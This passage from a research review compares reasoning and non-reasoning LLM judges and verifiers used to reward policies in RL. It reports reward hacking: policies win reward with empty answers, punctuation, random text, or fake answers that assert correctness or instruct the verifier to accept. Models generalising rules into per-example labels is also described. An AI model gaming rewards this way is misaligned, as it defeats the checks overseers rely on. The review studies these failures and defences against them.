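Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write short stories and found that the gold judge usually gave higher ratings to those trained with non-reasoning judges. In the Meta and Yale study, the reasoning judges had copied a stronger model's reasoning and the gold judge reasoned, neither of which was true in Raychev and colleagues' study. Either difference could explain why the results conflict.

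### The set-up

For their experiment in *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used votes from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, where members post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. They turned these votes into pairs of stories with a known preference. Vote counts also depend on how long a story has been online, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear margin between the two. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

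Raychev and colleagues used this data as follows:

1. They trained the gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, to name the higher-voted story in 21,000 pairs without reasoning first. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.
2. The gold judge labelled about 21,800 more pairs of Reddit stories.
3. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to predict these labels. The non-reasoning judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct verdicts. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO.
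4. Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt. A training judge picked the better one, and online DPO updated the policy. The main runs lasted about 460 steps.
5. Every ten steps, each policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training.

The reasoning judges were meant to receive a bonus for being right in both orders, but it had almost no effect, so in practice GRPO rewarded them only for correct judgements. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct judgement in a group, but GRPO then divided by the group's standard deviation, which had also doubled. If five of eight judgements are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29, whether a correct judgement earns 1 or 2.

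### What an Elo rating means

The gold judge's comparisons produce wins and losses, which the researchers convert into Elo ratings. If two policies have ratings R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the gold judge prefers a story from the first is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R₁ − R₂)/400))

Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 126 points raises the higher-rated side's chance to 67%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%.

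As with other Bradley–Terry scores, only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within one arena. An arena is a set of policies rated together by the same judge. A rating of 800 from the gold judge cannot be compared with one of 1,800 from a training judge, and the same policy can have different ratings in two of the gold judge's arenas.

### Higher peaks without reasoning

The researchers compared the two kinds of judge in eight settings, each with a fixed policy size and judge size. For each run, they took the highest gold rating the policy reached. A positive number in the table means the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked higher.

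| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
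| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Non-reasoning judges gave the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, and the average difference was 126 points. Five of the intervals are entirely above zero. However, the reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge more often on Reddit stories at every size.

A run's highest rating is partly luck, because it is the largest of about 47 noisy measurements. The researchers therefore also averaged each run's five best ratings. The non-reasoning judges again led in seven settings, by 107 points on average.

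Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. The clearest case is a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, which is over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues described it. With a fall that large, the gold judge would prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 about 85% of the time.

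In the same arena, an untrained reasoning judge produced a policy that peaked at only 542 but still had that score at step 460, slightly ahead of the trained judge's policy. Training the judge raised the peak by about 260 points, but the advantage was gone by the end of the run.

### The effect of size

With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, larger non-reasoning judges produced better policies, with peak scores of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 for judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger reasoning judges also helped, but less consistently. The policy peaked at 1,507 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and at 1,451 with the 14-billion-parameter one. A judge larger than its policy could therefore still be worth using.

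Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results from all 16 runs. Doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for non-reasoning judges and 116 for reasoning ones, measured by the average of the five best ratings. Non-reasoning judges led by 107 points on average, so doubling a judge's size mattered about as much as whether it reasoned. These estimates are rough, because the formula has six coefficients and only 16 runs to fit them. The study also compared judges of equal size, not judges that used equal computation. Since a non-reasoning judge writes far less, the same computation could run a larger one, which would probably widen its lead.

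With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies began to over-optimise sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a 4-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the researchers did not identify what the policies had learned to exploit.

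### How reliable is the result?

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as reasoning. One learned from correct verdicts by supervised fine-tuning and the other by trial and error through GRPO, so some of the difference in their results may come from GRPO itself.

The reasoning judges may also have trained for too long. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained better policies than the one with 82.3%, which came only 50 steps later in the same judge's training. Choosing each reasoning judge by the quality of the policies it trains, instead of by its accuracy, might have narrowed the gap in the main comparison, but the researchers did not try this across the eight settings.

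Each result comes from a single training run. The intervals in the table, estimated by resampling the recorded wins and losses, reflect uncertainty about the ratings but not how much a result would change if the judge or policy were trained again. Four of the eight settings also use the same pair of 4-billion-parameter judges, so one unusually poor reasoning judge could have affected half the comparisons.

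Individual ratings are also noisy. In the run that ended at 501, the gold rating fell from 577 over the last ten steps. Over the same ten steps, the rating of the policy trained with the untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542. These changes of 76 and 128 points are large compared with an average lead of 126, so the five-best averages are more trustworthy than the peaks.

A second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, did not confirm the lead. The researchers showed it 80 pairs of the best stories from two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It preferred the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge in 42 pairs and the other policy in 38. The researchers call this inconclusive because the 95% interval for the first policy's share runs from 42% to 63%, which includes 50%.

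The result is more troubling when set against the gold ratings:

| Judge size | Share predicted by the gold ratings | Share according to the second judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68% | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29% to 58% |
| 14 billion | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) | 47% to 76% |

In both settings, the predicted share lies above the interval. The second judge used a different rubric and saw each pair in only one order, so some disagreement was likely. Still, the gap suggests much of the lead depends on this particular gold judge.

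Another reason for doubt is that the stories were repetitive. With a policy and a non-reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. A pairwise judge cannot penalise this because it compares only two stories for one prompt, whereas readers would notice after a few stories. The policies trained with reasoning judges also converged on a style. In the 4-billion-parameter setting, though, they repeated lines less often, and the second judge slightly preferred the policy trained with the reasoning judge.

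The gold judge's 79% agreement with Reddit votes is also limited evidence about machine-written stories, because it was measured on stories written by people. In a *LitBench* study, readers generally agreed with a trained reward model about stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but neither of those models had been trained to score highly with that reward model. Model judges can also disagree widely with people about newer stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a model judge preferred stories by reasoning models to stories by non-reasoning ones 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 55.2% of the time. The same kind of judge had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories.

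### The two studies side by side

| | Meta and Yale study | Creative-writing study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges that produced higher gold scores | Reasoning | Non-reasoning, in 7 of 8 settings |
| Gold judge | Reasons | Does not reason |
| Training of the reasoning judges | Distillation from the gold judge, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Judging | Mostly pointwise | Pairwise |
| Policy training | GRPO | Online DPO |
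| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Texts the judges learned from | Other models' answers | Stories by people |
| Length of a run | Up to about 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |

Pairwise judging alone does not explain the reversal, because the reasoning judge also did better when Liu, Yu and colleagues tested pairwise judges. The choice of algorithm might matter, but neither team tried the other's algorithm.

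The task is a more plausible cause. Readers often vote for a story because it is funny or surprising, qualities that may be hard to justify in a chain of thought. Fein and colleagues found that their best non-reasoning judges agreed with Reddit votes 78% of the time, compared with 72% for judges that had copied GPT-4.1's reasoning. But Raychev and colleagues found that their reasoning judges were more accurate than their non-reasoning ones on the same kind of stories. The reasoning judges' problems began when a policy was training against them, so difficulty in judging stories cannot be the whole explanation.

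### Did the reasoning judges learn poor reasons?

Neither study found that reasoning protected a judge from over-optimisation when training rewarded only its verdicts. When Liu, Yu and colleagues left out distillation, policies gamed their reasoning judges much as they gamed non-reasoning ones. The creative-writing study trained its reasoning judges without distillation, and several of the policies trained with them declined well before training ended, but the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge was still at its highest rating at step 460.

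Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied what happens to a judge's reasons during such training. They used pairs of answers for which experts had explained their preferences, and measured how many of the experts' reasons a judge also gave. One prompt asked for adverts of no more than 100 characters. The better answer kept to the limit and said so in a heading. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose it, but o3 checked the lengths and gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the heading. A policy trained with a judge like o3-mini could earn reward by claiming to meet a limit that it had broken.

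The researchers then trained pairwise reasoning judges with GRPO in two ways. One group received a reward for a correct verdict. The other group's reward was

reward = verdict × reasons

where the verdict counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the score for reasons is higher when the judge gives more of the experts' reasons and puts them near the top of its list. A judge therefore earned nothing for good reasons with a wrong verdict, or for a correct verdict with none of the right reasons.

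| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reasons that the judge also gave | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Reasons that only praised one answer | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Judges rewarded only for their verdicts increasingly praised the winner without comparing it with the other answer. Their verdicts during training were about as accurate as those of judges that also learned to give good reasons, so checking the verdicts would not have revealed this change.

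The better-supervised judge also produced a better policy. That policy scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, against 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge and 41.1% before training. On hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, a difference within the margin of error. A language model assigned these scores, and tricks can inflate them, as they did for the Meta and Yale policies. The better-supervised judge was also more accurate on two static tests, so its reasons may not be the only cause of the better policy.

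This makes it plausible that the creative-writing judges learned shallow reasons that worked on Reddit stories and failed on the policies' stories. Raychev and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis but did not test it. They tried distillation on one 4-billion-parameter judge, using reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B. The distilled judge agreed with the gold judge 64.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% before training and 83.2% with GRPO, so they did not train policies with it. They also could not have copied the Meta and Yale recipe exactly, because their gold judge does not reason and so produced no reasoning to distil.

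Reinforcement learning on verdicts can produce a judge that works well for training a policy. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge this way, then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems without showing the judge the correct answers. The policy's average accuracy on five maths competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, compared with 36.1% when it was trained with the best of three scalar reward models. Accuracy was measured against the correct answers, so an error shared by two judges cannot explain the gain.

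That judge was almost 19 times as large as the policy and had been trained on the policy's own answers, two advantages that the judges in the creative-writing study lacked. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which reports the same work, also tests a judge trained on answers from another Qwen3 model. With that judge, the policy reached only 40.4%, less than the 41.9% it reached with a judge that had received no such training. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on stories written by people, which probably differ even more from what a policy writes late in training.

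Poor reasoning can explain why reasoning judges lost their advantage, but not why non-reasoning judges did better. Non-reasoning judges failed too in the Meta and Yale study, so something else must have helped them in the creative-writing study or made them look better than they were.

### Did the gold judge favour judges like itself?

In one study, the gold judge reasoned before scoring, and it gave higher scores to policies trained with reasoning judges. In the other, the gold judge did not reason, and it mostly gave higher scores to policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Judges of the same type may make the same errors, which the gold score would not reveal.

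The similarity was especially close in the creative-writing study, where the gold judge and the non-reasoning training judges were all Qwen3 models trained by supervised fine-tuning to name the better story. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may change a judge's preferences mainly on texts like its training data, so each judge may return to its earlier preferences as the policy's stories become less like Reddit stories. If the original Qwen3 models share those preferences when they do not reason, the gold judge and the non-reasoning judges would make the same mistakes, which could include rewarding a stock opening line.

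*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that judges often, but not always, favour related models. The researchers trained copies of a small model on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used those three models as judges. They measured favouritism by comparing a judge's win rate for its own student with the average from both judges in a pair. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure exceeds it by 20%. With Mistral-7B as the small model, the excess averaged 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

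*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found more broadly that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like themselves. The average correlation was 0.84, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Both studies concern judges and the models they assess, but neither tested whether a gold judge also favours policies trained by a similar judge.

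Some results count against this explanation. The verdict-only reasoning judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues had the same format as the gold judge, but the gold judge's scores for the policies trained with them still fell, so sharing a format is not enough to prevent a decline. In the creative-writing study, the gold judge did not reason, yet the untrained reasoning judge produced a higher peak (542) than the untrained non-reasoning judge (476). This 66-point lead is weak evidence, because there was only one run for each judge and the ratings are noisy.

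Both explanations could be true. Training on verdicts alone may have left the reasoning judges with no special protection against over-optimisation, which would explain their weak results. The gold judge's similarity to the non-reasoning judges may also have hidden some of the gaming of those judges, which would explain their unusually good results.

### Did the non-reasoning runs stop too soon?

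The length of the runs may also have made the non-reasoning judges look better. In the creative-writing study, the four best policies trained with non-reasoning judges peaked between steps 420 and 460, at or near the end of the recorded ratings. In the Meta and Yale study, such policies also improved at first, but later declined. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, but the creative-writing runs may have ended before most of the decline.

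Another test by Raychev and colleagues fits this. While training with a non-reasoning judge, they varied β, which controls how closely online DPO keeps a policy to its starting point. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. If the policies had already been gaming the judge in a way the gold judge could detect, letting them move further from their starting point should have lowered their ratings. The researchers continued some runs past step 460, but did not rate the later stories in the same arena as the earlier ones.

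### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A crossed experiment would combine both kinds of gold judge with every kind of training judge, and keep everything else the same. It could use the creative-writing data:

1. Train the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same Reddit votes twice, once to give its verdict directly and once to reason first. Choose versions with similar accuracy.
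2. Have each gold judge label the same pairs of stories.
3. From each set of labels, train three judges of equal size: a non-reasoning judge, a reasoning judge trained only on verdicts, and a reasoning judge that goes through distillation first. One outside model would write the reasoning for distillation in both cases, because the non-reasoning gold judge cannot supply any.
4. Train the same policy with each of the six judges, repeat each run three times, and continue well past step 460.
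5. Have both gold judges rate the stories from all 18 runs.

The two explanations predict different winners:

| | Rated by the non-reasoning gold judge | Rated by the reasoning gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| If supervised reasoning matters | Distilled reasoning judge | Distilled reasoning judge |
| If a shared format matters | Non-reasoning judge | Reasoning judges, distilled or not |

If changing the gold judge changed the ranking of the same stories, the gold judge's format would have to be part of the cause. If the distilled judge won under both gold judges, its advantage would not depend on sharing a format with the gold judge. A distilled judge might win only when it copies the gold judge's own reasoning, so it would be useful to add a seventh judge trained that way. People would still need to compare a sample of the stories, because both gold judges learn from the same votes and could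 share errors.

Part of this could be done without training any new policies, because Raychev and colleagues kept stories from their runs. Someone could train a reasoning gold judge on the Reddit votes and have it rate those stories again. The researchers themselves propose comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on early and late stories. If the two agree more on the late stories, the gold judge is probably reverting to the original model's preferences.

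## Does reasoning protect a judge that has a reference answer?

Maths and science questions often come with a known answer, and the judge then only has to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Researchers call a judge in this role a verifier. Two studies from 2025 found that policies could earn rewards from verifiers by giving answers with no content, even though the verifiers had the correct answer in their prompts. Reasoning did not reliably prevent this, and the most robust verifiers gave their verdicts directly. Those verifiers also had different training data from the others, so the lack of reasoning may not be what protected them.

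All the verifiers in these studies judge one answer at a time, so the results do not bear on pairwise judging.

### Why models replace rules

The simplest verifier is a program that extracts the policy's final answer and applies fixed rules to decide whether it equals the reference. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular ones on four collections of maths problems. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On the difficult Skywork-OR1 collection, a program that mostly compares strings accepted 78% of the correct answers, while two that also interpret mathematical notation accepted 86% and 88%. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. On questions from science and other fields, the programs accepted between 35% and 58% of the correct answers.

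False rejections train the policy against correct answers. Suppose five of the eight answers in a GRPO group are correct, but the program rejects one of the five because of its notation. The four accepted answers get an advantage of +1, and the rejected one gets −1, the same as the wrong answers. The problem grows as policies improve, since recall was lower on answers from stronger models. A language model can recognise many equivalent forms that nobody wrote a rule for, so developers have started to use models as verifiers.

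Policies can also game a program that checks only part of the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a general rule, such as one for telling which trains travel east, but checked only whether the output labelled the given examples correctly. Reasoning models trained with checkable rewards, such as GPT-5, listed a label for each example instead of finding a rule, while models without that training, such as GPT-4o, did not.

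### Better on tests, worse in training

Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model. The rules check every answer, and the model rechecks only those that the rules reject. The model can therefore reverse mistaken rejections, but it can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected.

They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. The policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, and training took about 26% longer.

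Next, the researchers fine-tuned the verifier on about 20,000 of its own judgements, all with verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. The verifier had produced these by judging each of a stronger model's answers several times. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

The better verifier was worse for training. After about 450 iterations, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's answers fell steeply. The policy's benchmark accuracy also collapsed, so GPT-4o's falling scores reflected a real decline. Even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. Rewards from the verifier's untrained parent had stayed close to GPT-4o's scores throughout training.

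The same thing happened on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on a collection of mostly science questions. On the science questions, the policy's best score on a graduate-level test was 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training. With rules alone, it reached 41.4%.

Most of the policy's rewarded answers were either a single punctuation mark or a long run of random characters. In one published example, the reference was 0.3, and the verifier used it to fill in the missing answer. Its reasoning described the punctuation mark as a set containing 0.3, then concluded that the two answers were equivalent. In another, the verifier copied out the random characters and declared them equal to the reference without comparing them.

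Fine-tuning had selected judgements only by their verdicts, so the reasoning had not been checked. The same was true of the judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained without distillation, and policies learned to exploit those judges too.

The untrained parent was also vulnerable, accepting a lone punctuation mark 24% of the time in a later test. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this. Another possible reason is that the trick earned less reward than the policy's other answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a controlled experiment in which the damage depended on how often the policy already triggered the error and how much more reward this brought than its other answers. If honest answers earn the reward half the time, a trick that works 24% of the time earns less than average, so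 GRPO discourages it. GRPO would reinforce the trick only on problems that the policy can rarely solve.

### Attacks on reasoning and non-reasoning verifiers

Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers directly. For 471 maths problems, they wrote 13 kinds of fake answer, including punctuation, random text, false assurances that the answer was correct, and instructions to accept it. They tested, among others, General-Verifier, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained in *General-Reasoner*, and the verifiers that Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained in *xVerify*. General-Verifier reasons before giving its verdict, while the xVerify models do not.

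| Verifier | Parameters | Reasons first | Trained to verify | Fake answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5 billion | Yes | No | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Yes | No | 12.3% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | 18.8% |
| General-Verifier | 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | 7.7% |
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | No | Yes | 0.1% |
| xVerify | 3 billion | No | Yes | 0.4% |

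Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's results. First, a fake answer can steer the free text that a reasoning verifier writes before its verdict, a step that a non-reasoning verifier skips. Second, a verifier trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers may learn to ignore irrelevant features, whereas one also trained to write reasoning has far more to model and may pick up misleading cues, such as a confident style.

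Models that reason at length were not the easiest to fool, which suggests that writing more reasoning does not simply give attackers more to work with. DeepSeek built its distilled models on the same Qwen2.5 base models as Qwen's own chat models, so the two kinds can be compared. Both write out some reasoning, but DeepSeek's write much more.

| Shared base model | Qwen's chat model | DeepSeek's long-reasoning model |
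|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 22.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2.6% | 1.8% |

The long-reasoning model accepted fewer fake answers in all four pairs, although the differences at the two larger sizes were small. Less reasoning alone therefore does not explain why xVerify was so robust.

xVerify also held up in policy training. With the 3-billion-parameter version in place of the reasoning verifier, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's score never exceeded 0.004 at the recorded steps, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. At step 550, the policy's accuracy on a set of competition problems was 21.7%, against 20.4% at the best checkpoint of the policy trained with the untrained reasoning model.

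### The judge that accepted empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar failure by accident. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions from many subjects, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Partway through, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty. The trained policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with only the same short phrase, of the kind that normally introduces a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of its answers.

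The judge was about ten times the size of the policy and was given the correct answer. To test how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten content-free answers to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Some were punctuation or a blank space, and the others were opening phrases in various languages. This table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Questions from many subjects | School maths | Average over five sets |
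|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

The researchers told the general-purpose judges to answer only yes or no. Most of these failures therefore came from judges that did not reason in writing, so judging directly does not by itself protect a judge from them.

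OpenAI's o1 is an exception, because it reasons privately before it replies. On questions from many subjects, it accepted far fewer empty answers than GPT-4o, which fits the idea that trained reasoning helps. On school maths, its lead was only four points. The two models differ in much besides reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Prompting a judge to reason

Earlier evidence suggested that reasoning should help. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes verifiers that had no reference answer, learned to reason, and took a majority vote over several judgements. Using one to choose among a model's solutions raised the share of school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar with four of their judges, which did have a reference answer. They asked each judge to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. Each cell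 shows the share of empty answers accepted before and after this change.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 51% → 5% | 9% → 35% | 66% → 43% | 55% → 31% |
| General reasoning | 62% → 35% | 15% → 24% | 77% → 67% | 83% → 48% |
| School maths | 88% → 96% | 13% → 88% | 83% → 97% | 79% → 78% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 79% → 81% | 22% → 52% | 88% → 83% | 86% → 43% |
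| Competition maths (AIME) | 54% → 38% | 4% → 4% | 89% → 57% | 82% → 8% |

The rate fell in 12 of the 20 cases and rose in 8. It rose on every set for Qwen2.5-7B and fell on every set for Llama-3-8B, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

Whether reasoning protects a judge also depends on the questions. With reasoning, the judges accepted 78% to 97% of empty answers on school maths but only 4% to 57% on competition maths. Zhao and colleagues have a hypothesis about large judges that could explain this. They noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the problem itself and compared its own solution, instead of the policy's answer, with the reference. A judge that makes this mistake will accept any answer to a problem it can solve. School maths is easy for these models, so asking them to reason may encourage the mistake. On competition problems, their own solutions would often disagree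 with the reference.

An experiment that hid the question from the judge supports this hypothesis. When Qwen2.5-72B was given only the reference and the policy's answer, and still replied just yes or no, the share of empty answers it accepted fell from 88% to 0% on school maths and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. Hiding the question is also less practical for these questions, because deciding whether two long answers agree often requires knowing the question.

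Zhou's judge had no reference answer, and having it write its own final answer before judging nearly eliminated false acceptances. A verifier already has the correct answer, so solving the problem itself adds little and may distract it from the answer it should be checking.

Voting could account for part of the change. If a judge accepts an empty answer 70% of the time and its five verdicts are independent, the majority will accept it 84% of the time, while a rate of 30% will fall to 16%. Voting can therefore raise high rates and lower low ones even if the reasoning has no effect. Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

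### A repair with 20,000 bad answers

Zhao and colleagues then trained judges to reject empty answers. They started with 160,000 examples from earlier work, each with a question, a reference, a policy's answer, and a yes-or-no label from Qwen2.5-72B. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences typically restate the task without solving anything, so they labelled all 20,000 as wrong. None of the sentences matched the ten answers used in the attack test.

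They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to output only the verdict, and called the results Master-RMs. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8%. The smaller version also agreed with human labels more than the model it started from did. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the starting model.

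Most of the improvement came without the 20,000 new examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the 160,000 original examples, accepted empty answers 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The new examples helped most in the worst cases. The highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer on any one set of questions was 11.5% for the earlier judge and 2.9% for the smaller Master-RM.

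Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies against judges with a similar repair. Retraining the judge on tricks the researchers had found cut the average number of false acceptances from 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses seen before. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

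### What the favourable reports compared

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports that reasoning makes a verifier harder to game. It describes two verifiers that compare maths and science answers with a reference. Seed-Verifier outputs only yes or no. Seed-Thinking-Verifier was trained to reason about whether they match, using reinforcement learning alongside ordinary maths problems. It handles equivalent answers such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288 consistently, while Seed-Verifier accepted them only sometimes.

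On 456 human-labelled answers, the reasoning verifier was right 99.3% of the time and the non-reasoning verifier 82.7%, or about three errors compared with 79. However, the developers had chosen these answers from cases that the non-reasoning verifier could not handle reliably. On the training examples, which were not selected this way, the reasoning verifier scored above 99% and the non-reasoning verifier above 98%. The developers published no attack tests and no comparison of policies trained with the two verifiers, so their claim about gaming remains untested.

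It is also unclear which verifier they used to train the final model. They name the non-reasoning verifier when describing the training data, but elsewhere call the reasoning verifier's rewards crucial.

Reasoning makes little difference on more ordinary test cases, so the selection of cases matters. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge two sets of several thousand answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one set, while increasing the cost by about half, and lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on the other.

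Ma and colleagues compared General-Verifier with a rule-based program, not with a non-reasoning model. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, General-Verifier accepted 78.7% and the program 22.2%. Because the sample contained no answers that Gemini had rejected, the test could reveal false rejections but not false acceptances, which are the errors a policy can exploit.

In training, General-Verifier also did better than the rule-based program. After 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, when trained with General-Verifier and 58.1% when trained with the program. The lead was 0.4 to 1.5 points on three other measures. General-Verifier probably did better because it accepted more correct answers. A run of 120 steps is also short compared with the 200 to 450 steps after which Huang and colleagues saw gaming begin.

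Longer runs by Huang and colleagues provide better evidence for General-Verifier. Combining it with rules produced better policies than rules alone on Skywork-OR1 (60.6% against 58.7%) and on the science questions (45.0% against 41.4%), with no sign of gaming on either. So one fine-tuned reasoning verifier can work in the same training where another failed. The science questions came from the General-Reasoner project, which also produced General-Verifier, and this may have helped the verifier on them.

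### Size, prompts, training data and chance

Size does not explain xVerify's advantage over the reasoning verifiers. Its smallest version has a third as many parameters as they do and accepted the fewest fake answers. Larger judges also didn't always do better in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty answers than those with 32 and 72 billion.

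Prompts may matter more. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests but only 1.2% of the fake answers in Huang and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different attacks and problems, but their prompts also differed greatly. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained verifiers left out the question, asked for a comparison with the reference, and told the judge to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues' prompt included the question and asked for only a yes or no.

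This also complicates the comparison between the fine-tuned verifier that failed in training and the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question and had no warning about nonsense. Huang and colleagues describe this difference in prompts for their accuracy tests, and the published examples of gaming show that the fine-tuned verifier used the same prompt during policy training. The prompt may therefore explain part of its weakness.

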